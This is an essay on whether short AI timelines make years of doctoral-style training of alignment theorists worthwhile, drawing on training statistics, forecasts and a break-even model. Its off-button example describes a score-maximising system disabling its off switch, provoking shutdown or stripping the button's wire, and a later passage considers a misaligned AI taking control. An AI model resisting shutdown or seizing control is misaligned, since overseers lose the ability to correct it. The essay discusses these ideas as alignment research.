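# Short AI timelines as an argument against slow training of alignment theorists

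## Slow training in alignment theory and the case against it

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on what makes an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it. Alignment theorists mostly write definitions, proofs and counterexamples, and run few experiments on existing models. One way into the field is slow training, in which newcomers spend several years on supervised study and research, as in a doctorate, before anyone expects them to lead theoretical work. Some people who worry about AI now think it is too late to start such training, because AI that transforms the world will arrive before the trainees have done enough useful work to justify the years spent.

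A typical problem in the field is how to design an AI system that lets people switch it off. Suppose a system always picks the action with the highest expected score, and it scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off first. If it estimates a 30% chance of being switched off, its expected score is 7, which it can raise to 10 by disabling the off button. Its designers could try to fix this by awarding points for being switched off. With an award of 12, the system does best by provoking someone into pressing the button, and with an award of 8, it still does best by disabling the button. With an award of exactly 10, it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button in working order. It will therefore pull out the button's wire if the copper would improve its score on the task even slightly.

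A beginner could easily stop at the award of 10, and no experiment would correct them. Testing a present-day chatbot would settle little, because chatbots don't maximise an explicit score in this way, and a simulation built on the beginner's own assumptions would only reproduce those assumptions. Someone who has watched a dozen such proposals fail will ask about the wire within minutes.

Most of the case for having a mentor is faster feedback. Adam Gleave (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, argues that testing an idea in AI safety research can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell at once how promising it is, so a supervised student gets meaningful feedback every week. Gleave adds that working without a mentor is a much greater disadvantage in fields that lack empirical feedback, and theory has almost none. With a mentor, the student slowly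 develops research judgment, the ability to choose good problems and to tell promising ideas from empty ones before there is proof. Even *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, whose writer began and then quit a German doctorate in AI safety, lists developing this judgment as a good reason to do one.

The dispute also depends on what people mean by the terms in timeline forecasts. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the next few years, predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more than that within a decade. "Transformative AI" is too loosely defined to bet on, so forecasters name narrower milestones. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI)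 as a system that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. In conversation, people reduce it to a single number, which causes confusion. One reader of Gleave's essay pointed out that "within ten years" doesn't mean "in about ten years", since the milestone might come in nine years or in one.

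Handoff is the point at which AI systems do most theoretical alignment research and people only direct or check it. Some alignment plans depend on it, including plans that Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, discussed in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, when they are rapidly improving AI themselves. Handoff need not coincide with transformative AI, since AI could take over theory before it transforms anything else, or transform the economy while humans still do much of the theory. For someone deciding whether to train as a theorist, the date of handoff probably matters more.

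### The argument in five premises

1. Training a theorist takes several years.
2. Transformative AI will probably arrive before the training ends or soon after.
3. A trainee produces little of value on the way.
4. Once such AI exists, a human theorist's work adds nothing, because AI does it better or because it comes too late.
5. Student and mentor have better uses for those years.

Therefore, such training should not begin.

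A sum shows how the parts fit together. Let $D$ be the expected value of what the person produces during training, $B$ what they produce between the end of training and transformative AI, and $A$ what they produce afterwards. Let $O$ be what the student and the mentor would otherwise have done with their time. The training is worth starting if

$$D + B + A > O.$$

Long training and early AI (premises 1 and 2) make $B$ small. If trainees produce little (premise 3), $D$ is also small. If human theory is worthless after transformative AI (premise 4), $A$ is zero. Premise 5 then only has to establish that $O$ is larger than the little value that remains from $B$ and $D$.

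The premises are not equally important. If human theorists can still contribute after transformative AI, its early arrival is no reason against training, because someone who qualifies three years later still has a career of useful work ahead. If AI does not arrive early, a theorist may have decades before becoming obsolete. The argument also needs the comparison with other uses of the time, since a student with nothing better to do loses nothing by training, however soon the AI comes.

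The other two premises can be weakened more. The length of training matters only relative to the arrival date. If six months were enough to train a theorist, few people's timelines would rule it out. The argument also holds if a trainee is fairly productive, as long as that person would have produced more elsewhere. "Little of value" can therefore be weakened to "less than the alternative", which makes it part of premise 5.

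If the alternative is good enough to beat a whole career in theory, the student should skip the training even if transformative AI is fifty years away. A lot of advice against doctorates, such as warnings about bad supervisors and unhappy students, also applies on any timeline, so it isn't evidence that short timelines are a reason to skip the training.

The claim that theorists will add nothing is also somewhat suspect, because it combines two reasons that apply in different situations. "AI does it better" applies only if handoff has happened and people can rely on what the AI systems produce. "It comes too late" applies only if people have already built the systems that the theory was supposed to make safe, and can't go back. Suppose AI has transformed the economy, but companies have paused before building anything stronger, and human theorists still find errors in the AI systems' proposals.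 Then neither reason applies, and $A$ is not zero.

### Training nobody, or training fewer

The argument has a strong conclusion, that nobody should begin slow training in alignment theory, and a weaker one, that fewer people should begin it or that trainees should take shorter programmes and start their own research earlier.

The strong form is much harder to defend, because the sum has to come out against training for every candidate. That includes an unusually gifted student who already produces good theory, has an available mentor and would be mediocre at anything else. The word "probably" in premise 2 adds to the difficulty, because it leaves some chance that transformative AI comes late and $B$ is large.

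The weak form requires only that shorter timelines push some people below the bar for a doctorate. A commenter on Lawsen (2023), *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, thought that the "personal fit bar" should rise as estimates shorten, and that fewer people should do PhDs "on the margin". Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, doubted that the right number of doctorates had changed much.

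### Who has argued for it

The five premises are a reconstruction. People who write about short timelines tend to state one or two of them, usually about doctorates or AI safety careers in general, and leave the rest implicit.

Jurkovic comes closest to making the whole argument. In a 2024 essay, Jurkovic tells readers to "speedrun everything": anyone who plans to do one thing in order to do another later should consider doing the later thing now. Only what must happen before AGI matters, Jurkovic argues, since "AGI can do the rest". In the accompanying scenario, humans can no longer contribute to the technical side of the research by the end of 2028. Jurkovic therefore claims that the date is early, that human technical work after it is futile and that acting at once is better, but does not state the argument's two premises about what training is like. Jurkovic's median date for AGI has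 since moved from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 and back. Between those changes, Jurkovic commented on the LessWrong copy of the essay that its recommendations still held. That may be right for "speedrun everything", but for someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2024, the later date moves AGI from the middle of the degree to about graduation.

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a 2025 post advising people who run student groups, states most bluntly that human researchers will have nothing left to do. Once AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs, the writer expects human AI safety researchers to be "largely obsolete", and concludes that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". The recommendations are milder than this premise and fit the weak form of the argument. The post advises groups to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could have an impact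 within two or three years, and to steer technically skilled students who would need longer towards governance. It also advises them to line up successors, partly because timelines might turn out longer than expected.

*Policy career planning*, an essay from the summer of 2026, says that a six-year PhD "before you do anything useful" makes sense in normal times but "seems insane" if superintelligence is near. The phrase "before you do anything useful" assumes that a trainee produces nothing useful during the PhD. The essay is also optimistic about faster routes, because many questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. Its writer has seen people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on some niche within 12 months. It's unclear how much of this transfers to alignment theory. A person can read everything written on a narrow policy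 question in a few months, but reading does little to show theorists which of their own ideas are empty.

Scientists outside alignment theory have heard similar warnings. In a June 2026 talk at Stanford, reported in Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic argued that if AGI may come within three years, the path from doctorate to postdoc to tenure is no longer a safe default, and that a single prompt to a new model may soon surpass two years of someone's research. Sohl-Dickstein advised choosing topics that benefit as AI improves, including AI safety, so this too is an argument for training differently. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), Phillip Isola of MIT reports hearing a cruder version from doctoral students in AI: "Anything I do this year will be done better by an AI next year." Isola answers that getting to next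 year's AI may require this year's work.

Others give the weak form of the argument as ordinary career advice. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* tells readers who can't get a relevant job right away to work out the minimum extra skills they need, and suggests one to three years of skill-building for people at the start of their careers. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, organisers say they will spend less time training new undergraduates. A commenter who knows the University of Chicago group replied that beginners need three years or more to reach an organisation that does good research. The commenter conceded that this is too slow for the dates in *AI 2027*, but said the work still makes sense because student groups have much more influence if there are five years or more to go.

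Several writers reject particular premises. Lawsen calls it "badly wrong" to treat a doctorate as a pure delay, since doctoral students do research. Lawsen's example is Alex Turner's thesis, much of which is alignment theory, in this case mathematics about when AI agents tend to seek power. Lawsen also thinks it very unlikely that work done after AGI would be totally useless. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put them all out of work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 interview written up by Robert Wiblin, granted that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, but rejected blanket advice to take on only projects that produce results within a year or two. Ord would rather have people specialise in different time horizons, which leaves room for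 some slow training and is hard to reconcile with the strong form.

### A different claim: that theory itself is worthless

Even if it is too late to train theorists, the claim that it is too late for theory needs separate support, because it is about research by people who can already do it. People often infer the second claim from the first.

The case against slow training has supporters. Leopold Aschenbrenner complained in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real machine learning models. If that objection is good, it holds on any timeline and applies to professors as much as to first-year students. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early home of alignment theory, said in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and its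 June 2024 newsletter covered its decision to part ways with its Agent Foundations team, which did theory. Those were decisions about what one organisation should fund, and they don't show whether a student would waste five years by spending them with a good mentor.

Researchers disagree about how much short timelines reduce the value of alignment theory. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but in a 2026 interview with Tom Reed he still called for a much broader range of theoretical and empirical alignment research. Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argued that even unfinished theory is useful because AI systems could continue it. Charbel-Raphaël, an AI safety researcher, replied to Nesov that he disagreed, and guessed that short timelines make such research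 less useful by "probably a factor of 10", largely because it takes time away from testing existing systems and working on policy. That reduction also applies to a trainee's future research, and the trainee needs years of preparation before doing it at full strength.

Someone can, without contradiction, want today's theorists to write down everything they can this year and want nobody to start a doctorate to join them. Someone who thinks little of current alignment theory might still send a student to a good theorist for a few years because, as Gleave notes, skill in developing and judging ideas is useful in many other jobs.

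## How long it takes to train an alignment theorist

Universities don't award degrees in alignment theory, so the closest comparison is a doctorate in a related subject. In the United States, the median mathematician who finished a doctorate in 2024 had started the doctoral programme 5.8 years earlier, according to *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles by sex*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The median was 7.0 years for philosophers and scholars of religion, whom NCSES's *Humanities research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field* counts together. For computer scientists it was 5.6 years, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. NCSES takes its figures from the yearly Survey of Earned Doctorates.

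| Field of doctorate (2024) | Median years from start of doctoral programme | Median years from start of graduate school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Statistics | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Computer and information sciences | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Philosophy and religious studies | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These figures leave out everyone who gave up and everyone still working on a thesis in year nine. They also include time that an alignment theorist might not need. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper on how departments should adapt, lists the usual parts of an American programme as courses, problem sets, written and oral examinations, reading courses, seminars, a dissertation proposal, the dissertation and its defence. Some of these mainly let a department certify that students can do research, rather than teaching them how to do it.

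A PhD in mathematics or statistics takes about as long as it did fifty years ago. The median time in graduate school was 6.3 years for students who finished in 1974 and 6.1 for those who finished in 2024, even though students had gained email, search engines and online access to most of the literature. Maybe learning to do research takes about six years whatever the tools, but funding and the job market probably explain much of the length. The median rose to 7.2 years in 1994 before falling again, and it's hard to believe that students learned more slowly in the 1990s. The figures are therefore a better guide to how long universities keep students than to how long students need.

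### Why conceptual researchers start slowly

In the winter and spring of 2024, staff at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, sorts researchers into three types based on these interviews. "Iterators" run many experiments and learn from the results. "Amplifiers" know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators. "Connectors" are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments, and the report's examples include Paul Christiano and Alex Turner. Connectors are the closest match to alignment theorists, though the category is broader because most Connectors can also run experiments.

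Connectors often take a long time to start doing work that matters, because they first have to absorb several rival ways of thinking about the problem. Inexperienced Connectors "tend not to contribute much", while experienced ones can change the direction of the whole field. An organisation that hires an Iterator from outside AI safety may need six months or more to train them, but even inexperienced Iterators can contribute a lot to a team with many experiments to run.

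The interviewees repeatedly told MATS that to develop mature skills, Connectors need to argue regularly about their ideas with a circle of people, as well as study and run experiments. This training is hard to provide because the people worth arguing with are mostly short of time, and yams and colleagues add that it yields few outputs along the way.

This supports premises 1 and 3 fairly directly, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, MATS asked organisations whom they wanted to hire, and most small AI safety organisations form around the ideas of one Connector, who needs people to test those ideas and has little use for a colleague with competing ones. An inexperienced Connector could have a decent idea and still look useless to such an employer. Second, the report focuses on strongly experimental research and says there were few openings for purely theoretical work.

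The other reason is selection, since "Inexperienced Connectors" include many people who will never be good at this. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, replied that there were plenty around whose ideas weren't very good. According to the report, the most widely accepted way to spot a promising Connector is for several experts to talk with them at length, usually over weeks. A student whom a mentor has picked that carefully should do better than the average beginner. Supervised students also usually start on the mentor's problem, so they avoid the most common way to waste a year.

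MATS lasts 10 weeks, with an optional four-month extension. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd, who managed and edited the MATS report, wrote that the programme was far from the best training ground for Connectors, who often take years to develop and would ideally get 12 to 24 months of training. A newcomer who completed that training might still not be ready to lead research. The figure is one experienced organiser's estimate, and Kidd offered no data for it.

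PIBBSS, the programme Kidd was funding, recruits people with research experience in other sciences and helps them apply it to AI safety. That should shorten training, since they already know how to do research. But Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, replied to Kidd that its first two years of research output had been somewhat disappointing. She had seen many intriguing theoretical projects fail because they lacked feedback. If experienced academics have this trouble, research skill from another field probably doesn't replace the judgment an alignment theorist needs.

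### What a few months of training produce

Dovetail, a small research group, offers one of the few detailed examples of training in pure alignment theory. It works on agent foundations, a branch of the field that seeks mathematical definitions of things like agents, goals and models of the world. Its first fellowship had four fellows and lasted about three months, from late 2024 into early 2025. The fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. They produced no papers, which the organiser attributed to their not yet having results that deserved one.

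The organiser concluded that it takes about three months to bring people up to speed in agent foundations, and longer for them to make useful progress. The organiser also took some of the blame, because the four fellows had four separate projects, which were too many for one person to follow, and writing explanations took time away from new results. The organiser had spent three years on research without producing a result. This is some evidence that the field can be slow, but it also suggests that the fellows might have done better under a more experienced theorist.

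Three months overstates how much work went into this. By mid-February 2025, Dovetail had paid the four fellows about $24,000 at $25 an hour. That is 960 hours in total, or 240 hours each, which is six weeks of full-time work at 40 hours a week. In *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, which advertised the next round, Dovetail said that people need roughly six weeks to learn enough of the concepts to see how they relate to the research problems. The three-month and six-week estimates may well describe the same amount of work.

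The 2025 round lasted 10 weeks, and Dovetail could extend it to a full year for some fellows. In its advertisement, Dovetail warned that results usually take longer than 10 weeks and said it expected the group who stayed on to produce something about once a quarter. One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, was faster than this, joining in November 2025 and finishing a paper with new theorems by 4 February 2026.

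*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an earlier theorem about AI agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. The theorem shows that an outsider can work out how such an agent's environment behaves from which goals the agent pursues. Suppose the outsider wants to know how often pressing a certain lever opens a door. They let the agent bet either that the door will open at most $k$ times in the next 100 presses or that it will open more than $k$ times. A capable agent picks the more likely bet. If it prefers "more than $k$" up to $k = 29$ and "at most $k$" from $k = 30$, the door opens on about 30% of presses. The agent's choices therefore contain a model of its world, even if nobody built one into it.

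The earlier proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes removed both assumptions and showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. This is a real contribution to the field, and Cifuentes made it within about three months of joining.

It doesn't follow that a beginner can learn to do this in three months. Dovetail accepts everyone from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdocs, but requires them all to be ready for research at the level of graduate mathematics. More importantly, the organisers had already found the problem. Their advertisement listed adapting this theorem as a possible project, and suggested looking for a more plausible set of goals. A large part of a research leader's job is deciding which theorems matter and seeing where their assumptions are too strong, and trainees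 can evidently prove useful results long before they can do this.

Other fellows in the same round seemed to progress more slowly. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* announced five talks for January and February 2026. Besides Cifuentes's, one had a title that reads like a theorem, and the other three mostly explained or surveyed existing ideas. One of those three speakers was a physics undergraduate who had known about AI safety for only about a year. Good explanations are useful in a field where few people write them, but they wouldn't justify starting a six-year training programme.

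### Which parts of the training can be shortened

Since 2026 a student has been able to ask an AI system for help with almost any graduate mathematics. If that cuts the training from six years to two, premise 1 becomes much weaker. How much time it saves depends on what takes up the six years.

Learning the background mathematics and the literature is probably the easiest part of the training to speed up. In September and October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematicians at MIT, surveyed other early-career mathematicians about AI in math. They received 268 replies, about 85% of them from graduate students, and published a sample of the comments in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). One respondent understands papers much faster because most questions no longer have to wait for a meeting with an advisor. Another can quickly find a key lemma in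 a textbook of thousands of pages. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), written by mathematicians thinking about the future of the PhD, says that learning can now go faster than earlier generations could have imagined.

Alignment theory has less to gain from AI tutoring than most of mathematics does. A student of algebraic geometry has decades of difficult papers to read, whereas Dovetail estimates that the basic concepts of agent foundations take six weeks to learn. Its organisers say they have met many undergraduates who already know enough mathematics to start. For such a student, an AI tutor that doubled reading speed might save a month or two.

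AI also gives faster feedback on proofs. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues said that proving a lemma used to take a few days and now takes an hour. But *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* points out that AI can produce large amounts of fluent but incorrect mathematics, so a student who can't yet spot a bad proof still needs someone who can, or software that checks proofs.

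Research judgment is harder to speed up. A rough model helps to show why. Suppose a student needs $b$ months of background study and then has to see $n$ research ideas through to success or failure, each of which takes $t$ months. The training then takes

$$T = b + nt.$$

If background study takes a year and the student needs to see a dozen ideas through, at Gleave's figure of six months each, the training takes seven years. If a mentor or an AI system cuts each attempt to one month, the training takes two years. These numbers are only illustrative, and students can also learn from watching other people's ideas fail. But in the seven-year example, halving the length of each attempt saves three years, compared with six months from halving the background study.

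AI shortens an attempt only if it can do the slow part. In ordinary mathematics the slow part is often the proof, but in alignment theory it is often noticing that a definition has missed something. In the off-button example, the proof for the award of 10 takes a minute. Thinking of the copper wire is the hard part, and proving things faster doesn't help with that. An AI system that pointed out the wire would save the student time, but the student would then get less practice at finding such flaws.

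Some survey respondents raise the same worry. One sometimes asks AI to explain an argument step by step, and finds that each time this replaces the struggle, the next struggle is harder. Another gets stuck less often thanks to AI's suggestions, but has missed obvious observations that weren't among them, because after seeing five ideas "it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". In the model, AI reduces $t$ but may increase $n$, because students learn less from each attempt. If attempts take half as long but students need twice as many, training takes just as long.

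Other respondents' experience suggests the opposite. One reported spending less time on small details and more on the big picture and formulating problems, which is close to practising judgment directly. A student who can test ten ideas in the time it once took to test two will also see more ideas fail. The direction of the overall effect is therefore unclear, and it probably depends a lot on how students use the tools.

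In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) try to let students gain speed from AI without losing practice at solving problems. Both work at MIT, where they help to run a research programme for high-school students. They want students to ask AI for hints, clarifying examples and problems that expose what they haven't understood, but not for solutions. They expect mathematicians to spend less of their careers solving problems, but want students to keep doing it as training. They also propose small research groups that discuss a problem among themselves before the group leader gives the group's notes to an AI system. The students then divide up the AI's response and check it. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue between two mathematicians, suggests a simpler exercise in which students try to rebuild, without help, an argument that an AI system helped them to understand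 a few days earlier.

Etingof and Gerovitch think graduate study should put less weight on early specialisation and quick publication, and more on breadth, depth, communication and judgment. They say expertise "requires years of training, research, and immersion in a professional culture". They would use the time that AI saves to teach more, not to shorten the doctorate. This makes sense for a university that expects to be training mathematicians in 2040, but someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 might prefer to finish sooner and know less.

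All of this evidence comes from what mathematicians think about their own learning, and people are often wrong about that. Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an informal temperature check and circulated it through colleagues and group chats, so the respondents weren't a random sample. A proper test would give AI tutors to some doctoral students and not others, and compare the problems they chose several years later. Nobody has had time to complete that test with current systems. Etingof and Gerovitch date AI's ability to do mathematical research to 2026, so no student has yet gone through a whole doctorate with its help.

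### A range for length and output

The evidence on alignment training itself is even thinner, consisting of interviews, the opinions of people who run programmes, and results from small groups. These programmes mostly measure results visible by the end of a summer. In *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, for example, six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or better. None of the programmes described here has followed a cohort for years to find out who became a good theorist, how long it took, or how many would have become one without the programme.

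Someone with a strong bachelor's degree in mathematics probably needs two to six years of full-time training before they can lead theoretical work. Two years, about the longer end of Kidd's 12 to 24 months, would require a good mentor and a student who is already close to research level. Six years is the usual length of an American doctorate. A student who comes through philosophy could take seven or more, while someone who already has a doctorate in mathematics or physics might need only one or two. Premise 1 therefore holds for most undergraduates but is doubtful for experienced researchers who could retrain. Students can also leave a doctorate early, so starting one doesn't commit them to six years.

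In the first few months, most trainees will produce explanations of other people's work and perhaps a small result. By the end of the first year, a weak or poorly supervised trainee may still have nothing new, while a strong one could have several modest theorems on problems that a mentor chose. From the second year on, it seems reasonable to expect one or two such results a year from a good student, and some will do much better, as Turner's thesis shows. Premise 3 is therefore roughly right about the first year and too pessimistic about the later ones, if one counts results without asking who else could have produced them. That question matters more than it did when Cifuentes's paper came out, because by October 2026 Etingof and Gerovitch were reporting that AI could generate a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. Small extensions of known theorems are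 good exercises for a trainee, but they are also the work that a mentor can now most easily get from AI.

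## How the likely dates of transformative AI change the value of training

Someone who begins five years of training in December 2026 will finish at the end of 2031. Premise 2 of the argument against slow training is that transformative AI will probably arrive before then or soon after. Several well-known forecasters now expect it much sooner.

### The forecasts of late 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. Roughly, this means an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the group member who expected this milestone soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues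 also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, puts the main measurement at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

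Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the speed-up may not extend from well-specified tasks to "messy" ones, which are harder to define and to grade automatically. This qualification is important for alignment theory because most of the field's work is messy in this sense; for example, no automatic test would have caught the copper wire in the off-button problem.

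Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise, and used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, gives a date before the end of 2027. Extrapolating workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Running their existing model and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support for these dates than it appears.

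The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The forecasters call a pause or a substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent". A student instead needs a forecast of when AI will arrive that includes the chance of a slowdown.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot. *AI 2027* depicted AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence within the year. By December 2025 the group's median dates for automated coding were years later, but they have moved earlier at every update since. The milestone in this table is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

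| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), and the third from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. By November the group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Even with its most aggressive model, the group had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. Either AI sped up in a way the group had thought very unlikely, or METR's estimate is too high. Both possibilities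 are reasons not to base a five-year plan on this month's median.

### Forecasters who expect later dates

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of the pace of AI progress alarmed people. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better software, so to double the overall pace, AI would have to make software improve two or three times faster. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply, so on a simple model their own work has to go four to nine times faster. Because easy discoveries run out, Cotra puts the figure at about ten. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a twelvefold speed-up. If this compounds, with better AI making researchers faster still, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

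Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first used similar reasoning but came to doubt it. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best AI models, which is hard to believe. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to avoid going back from its current models to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3. Going back to an older model is a smaller loss than having no AI, so 1.3 is too low for the total effect. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, a cause that METR didn't rule out. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, that growth alone would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

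These objections weaken the case for a runaway acceleration, since a speed-up that Anthropic bought with extra chips isn't self-reinforcing. They weaken the straight-line extrapolation less, because it assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it. Tadepalli's best point is that METR's evidence, which concerns the automation of AI research, doesn't show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. That step might require data that takes years to collect.

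Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They don't give a date for transformative AI.

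The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is somewhere in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. When people who follow AI closely predict a later date, they often mean 2029.

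### Which milestone ends a theorist's usefulness

Almost all of these dates are for milestones that don't directly involve alignment theory. An automated coder wouldn't put a theorist out of work. A superhuman AI researcher might, but it is defined by what an AI company would prefer for its own research, which is mostly building models and running experiments on them. AI could be very good at this and still mediocre at noticing that a definition has missed something. Top-expert-dominating AI would by definition be better at theory, except for whatever few tasks "virtually all" leaves out.

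Handoff, the point when AI systems do most theoretical alignment research, therefore probably comes around these last two milestones. Lifland and colleagues think both could well arrive in 2027, so on their view it hardly matters which one handoff is closer to. On Tadepalli's view, though, the two might be far enough apart for a theorist to have a career between them.

A theorist's usefulness could also end at the "Point of No Return", which Mowshowitz lists along with handoff. After that point, human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. If a misaligned AI takes control in 2028, theorists who qualify in 2031 will be no use to anyone, even if AI never becomes good at their subject. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months at the current pace.

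The date that matters to a trainee is the earlier of the two, setting aside any value in directing and checking AI systems after handoff. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and law firms delays neither date, so the reassuring part of Kapoor and colleagues' position for a trainee is the gap on open-ended tasks. Nobody has published a forecast of this earlier date, so a trainee has to guess it from forecasts of other things.

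### The break-even multiplier

Suppose that this date has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median of $M$ years from now. It then behaves like a radioactive atom with a half-life of $M$ years, and the chance that it still hasn't come after $t$ years is $2^{-t/M}$. Someone who starts work today can expect to do useful work for

$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-t/M}\,dt = \frac{M}{\ln 2} \text{ years.}$$

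Someone who first trains for $T$ years and produces nothing in that time can expect

$$\int_T^\infty 2^{-t/M}\,dt = 2^{-T/M}\,\frac{M}{\ln 2} \text{ years.}$$

The trained person has fewer useful years, so each has to be worth more. The break-even multiplier is how many times more valuable a trained person's year must be for the training to match starting work at once, and here it is the ratio of the two:

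$$k = 2^{T/M}.$$

If the median time to transformative AI is two years, for example, someone who starts work today can expect 2.9 useful years, and someone who trains for five years first can expect about half a year. The trained person's work then has to be 5.7 times as valuable per year to make up the difference.

Trainees usually produce some work during training. If a trainee works at a fraction $r$ of the untrained rate, the multiplier falls to $r + (1-r)\,2^{T/M}$.

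| Median $M$ | Five years, no output | Five years, half output | Two years, no output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 1 year | 32 | 16.5 | 4 |

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for top-expert-dominating AI has a median roughly one year away. Taken at face value, this means five years of training would have to make a person about 32 times as productive to be worthwhile, or 16.5 times if they do some useful work during training. Mowshowitz's view is closer to the two-year row. With a median at the start of 2030, the required multiplier would be about 3.

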